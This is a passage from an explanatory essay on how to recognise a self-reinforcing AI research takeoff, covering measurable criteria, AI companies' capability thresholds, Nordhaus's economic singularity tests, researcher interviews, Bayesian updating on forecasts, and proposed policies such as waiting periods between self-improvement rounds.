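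For the time horizon, the takeoff reading assumes that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months at the end of 2026. If each took only 10% less, the reading would be 2.8 months and the criterion would not be met despite a real acceleration. A looser threshold would detect it but would also be easier to cross by chance. The horizon will also be hard to measure, because even at a steady pace it would reach about 400 hours by the end of 2027, and METR would need tasks that take a skilled person ten weeks.

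The fixed-compute experiment bears most directly on an intelligence explosion because it removes the other main cause of fast progress, buying more chips. A company would give its research agents a fixed set of chips and record how long each successive doubling of its software's efficiency took. The 70% comes from the earlier example, in which the doublings took 6, 5.0 and 4.2 months. The experiment could take well over a year, and a finding that worked only in small models would inflate the result.

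Counting research decisions is harder, because an agent makes thousands of trivial ones. Evaluators could weight each decision by the compute it commits, so that choosing a large training run counts for more than choosing a file name. They would also have to check how often people reject the AI's proposals, because if managers approved a thousand in a row without reading them, the AI would in practice be making the decisions.

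Output per hour is the slowest of the four criteria. It can rise for bad reasons. In the United States, it jumped in 2020 partly because many low-paid workers lost their jobs. If the other three were met and this one wasn't, the most likely explanation would be a takeoff confined to AI research, rather than no takeoff.

Precise criteria have a drawback. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a forecasting researcher who says of limits on AI, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A time horizon, for example, is easy to measure but is not itself the danger people fear. This is a good reason to use several criteria, but it doesn't justify vague ones.

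### Thresholds that companies already use

The largest AI companies have written down levels of AI research ability at which they would tighten security or other safeguards. The versions below date from 2025.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As helpful as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated research, shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
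| Anthropic | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Can fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| Google DeepMind | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI and Anthropic both define the higher level with a number, which is more useful than a word like "substantially" if someone can measure it accurately enough. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, but the range was 1.3 to 3, too wide to tell whether a company is just above or just below a factor of two. Anthropic's threshold also uses an earlier baseline than METR's estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

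OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up over the 2024 pace of progress, would be easier to recognise, but the company would recognise it late. If it waited three months to be sure, it would already have made as much progress as it did in fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

Thresholds can force a decision. On September 1, two weeks after the report that OpenAI was rewriting its rules, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the critical level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it, which required stronger safeguards. The weakness is that one company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result.

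OpenAI has also set itself deadlines. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though he said the company might fail completely. OpenAI declared the intern finished on schedule, but an outside judge might have hesitated to agree because people still often had to step in on longer tasks. The 2028 goal will cause the same disagreement unless someone decides beforehand how much help a true researcher may have. One possible rule is that the system must choose a research question, run the experiments and produce an improvement that OpenAI uses in its next large model, while people only watch.

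### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus set out criteria of this kind well before the current AI boom. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), first circulated in 2015, defines a singularity as a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI.

In the model behind the tests, the number of workers is constant and machines become 10% more effective every year. Leaving aside new investment, annual output growth is then roughly 10% times the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. Output grows by about 3% a year if that share is 30%, and by about 8% if it is 80%.

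Whether machines' share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. If it is above 1, machines replace workers fairly easily, so machines' share rises as they become more plentiful. Growth then accelerates even though technology keeps improving at the same rate. If the elasticity is below 1, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25.

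This gives six predictions:

| What Nordhaus measured | If a singularity were near | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Slowing down |
| Share of income going to capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital compared with output | Rising | Falling slightly |
| Share of capital that is computers, software and the like | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
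| Wage growth | Speeding up | Slowing down |

Hanson notes that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. According to the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the other two trends were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

Some of the readings have changed since. American output per hour grew by 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with a little over 1% in the 2010s. Workers' share of business income fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, so capital's share rose. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. But wages showed no sign of rapid growth, as hourly pay rose only about 1% faster than prices in 2025.

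These figures fit an ordinary boom at least as well as a takeoff. Output per hour also grew by around 3% a year during the dot-com boom, when companies were spending heavily on telecoms equipment. Furman's figure overstates AI's contribution because the United States imports much of its AI equipment, and imports don't add to US output.

Nordhaus's tests would detect a singularity that had reached shops, hospitals and building sites, but they could miss one under way inside three or four companies. The negative result is therefore good evidence that economic growth wasn't about to accelerate sharply, but weak evidence about AI research.

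### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

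The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviewers looked for people who had published on self-improvement, and found others through their own contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Researchers who dismiss the subject are unlikely to have agreed to an hour-long interview about it.

The split within the sample is more informative. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said that companies have investors to impress, while a professor said that academics are expected to criticise. All of these explanations may be true. Seven colleagues who agree also count as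 fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence, because they see the same results and talk to one another.

The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds, which produced some criteria fixed in advance:

- One company researcher suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, and guessed that it was five doublings away.
- A PhD student wanted AI to propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that it works in a model with 30 billion weights.
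- A non-profit researcher wanted AI to train a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself.
- A researcher at a large technology company wanted models to get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on.

The first of these milestones has probably been met. The researcher assumed four months per doubling, which would have put it in spring 2027. METR's reading of about a working week came in November 2026, roughly half a year early, though on a changed set of tasks. Unfortunately, the researcher didn't say what would follow from meeting it. A milestone is much more useful if the person who proposes it says beforehand how far it would change their mind.

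Outsiders may not see the next milestones. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Progress could then appear to slow, judging by the public record, just as it sped up inside the companies.

Some well-known people have put dates on their expectations:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Deadline |
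|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI may be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously | January 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years | October 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | End of 2027 |

Amodei's "may" makes his forecast hard to score. Legg's is the easiest to score because it has both a probability and a date (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. He has also been unusually consistent, since his average estimate for human-level AI was already 2028 in 2011.

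Legg gives minimal AGI before 2028 a 65% chance. Suppose a sceptic gives it 20%. If it arrives in time, Legg will have given the actual outcome 3.25 times the probability that the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome about 2.3 times the probability that Legg did (80% against 35%). A neutral observer could reasonably use these ratios to judge how far to shift trust from one to the other, if Legg and the sceptic agree on whether the system counts as minimal AGI.

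### Working out how far to update

The same arithmetic applies to the table of criteria. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing takeoff is under way. Before looking at a new measurement, they estimate that it would have a 60% chance of crossing the threshold in a takeoff and a 20% chance in an ordinary boom. Crossing the threshold is therefore three times as likely in a takeoff.

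It is easiest to work with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the odds become

(1/4) × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The person should consider a takeoff much more likely than before, but still less likely than not.

If the measurement falls short, the probability of a takeoff must drop. The chance of falling short was 40% under a takeoff and 80% under a boom, so the odds of a takeoff halve to 1 to 8, or 11%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a high reading but leave it unchanged after a low one isn't testing anything. Writing the estimates down first also makes it harder to decide, after a low reading, that a takeoff would have looked like that anyway.

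The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the person reads about the measurement in a newspaper and then in a blog post, and multiplies the odds by three each time. The odds of a takeoff rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, although nobody has measured anything new.

Overlap between sources isn't always so obvious. METR's finding about Anthropic, for example, appeared in METR's own report, in news stories and in the arguments of several forecasters. The papers on the returns to research also share most of their data. If a second source adds a little new analysis of the same measurements, one might judge its evidence only 1.2 times as likely under takeoff as without takeoff, given what the first source has already shown. The odds of takeoff then rise from 0.75 to 0.9, and the probability from 43% to 47%.

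The final estimate also depends on the starting one. With the same evidence, someone who began at 5% should end at about 14%, and someone who began at 50% should end at 75%. They still disagree, but both estimates should have risen. If one of them hasn't changed, they probably disagree about what the evidence means, and can argue about that instead.

### Decisions that can't wait

Some decisions don't depend on the exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if a takeoff came. It is worth taking whenever the chance of a takeoff is above 5%, whether that chance is 11%, 20% or 43%. If the precaution costs $10 million, the chance has to be above 50%, and it makes sense to look for more evidence unless the evidence would come too late to act on.

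Being late is a serious problem because laws take years to pass and the time horizon doubles in less than four months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Decisions therefore can't wait if they are cheap, slow to carry out and useless if made too late. One is to collect data, because nobody can go back in 2028 to find out how often researchers overruled their agents in 2026. Another is to give outside evaluators access to the companies, since three of the four criteria above are measurements of AI or AI research, and two of them need a company's cooperation. Companies also need to protect model weights before somebody steals them. A government that may want to stop a dangerous training run needs the legal power to do so before the run begins.

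In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would cover much of this. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. A "speed limit" would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

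A 60-day waiting period would limit the feedback loop to at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, which rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense. Companies might get around it by making many small improvements, so that no system is "significantly" more capable than the last. Even with six rounds a year, growth could be very fast if each round brought a large improvement.

Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effects. These are median estimates from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

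| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days throughout a takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, by law | 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |

In the model, a six-week training delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The model describes a process that nobody has observed, and its estimates have wide ranges. The comparison is still useful, because a six-week training delay sounds more effective than a 14-day wait but had much less effect in the model.

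Lifland mainly objects that all this is far too little. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and the American lead over China isn't nearly that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it and that its safety standards, though meant as an example to others, are still "woefully inadequate".

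David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the proposals go too far. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, than on official approval. Liability applies to whatever goes wrong, so nobody has to forecast a takeoff. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less than it should. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

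In Wits University's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026), Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems, argues that talk of superintelligence distracts people from ordinary questions, such as who approves an AI system, who checks its output and who answers for its mistakes. An unreliable system with too much access can do great harm without any ambitions of its own. Whether or not a takeoff is coming, Naidoo is right that these questions need answers now. Most of Amodei's proposals would help to answer them.

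A pause is different because it would cost a great deal if the present boom turned out to be an ordinary one. The probability therefore matters much more when deciding whether to pause. So does the time needed to make a superintelligent system safe, which none of the four criteria measures.
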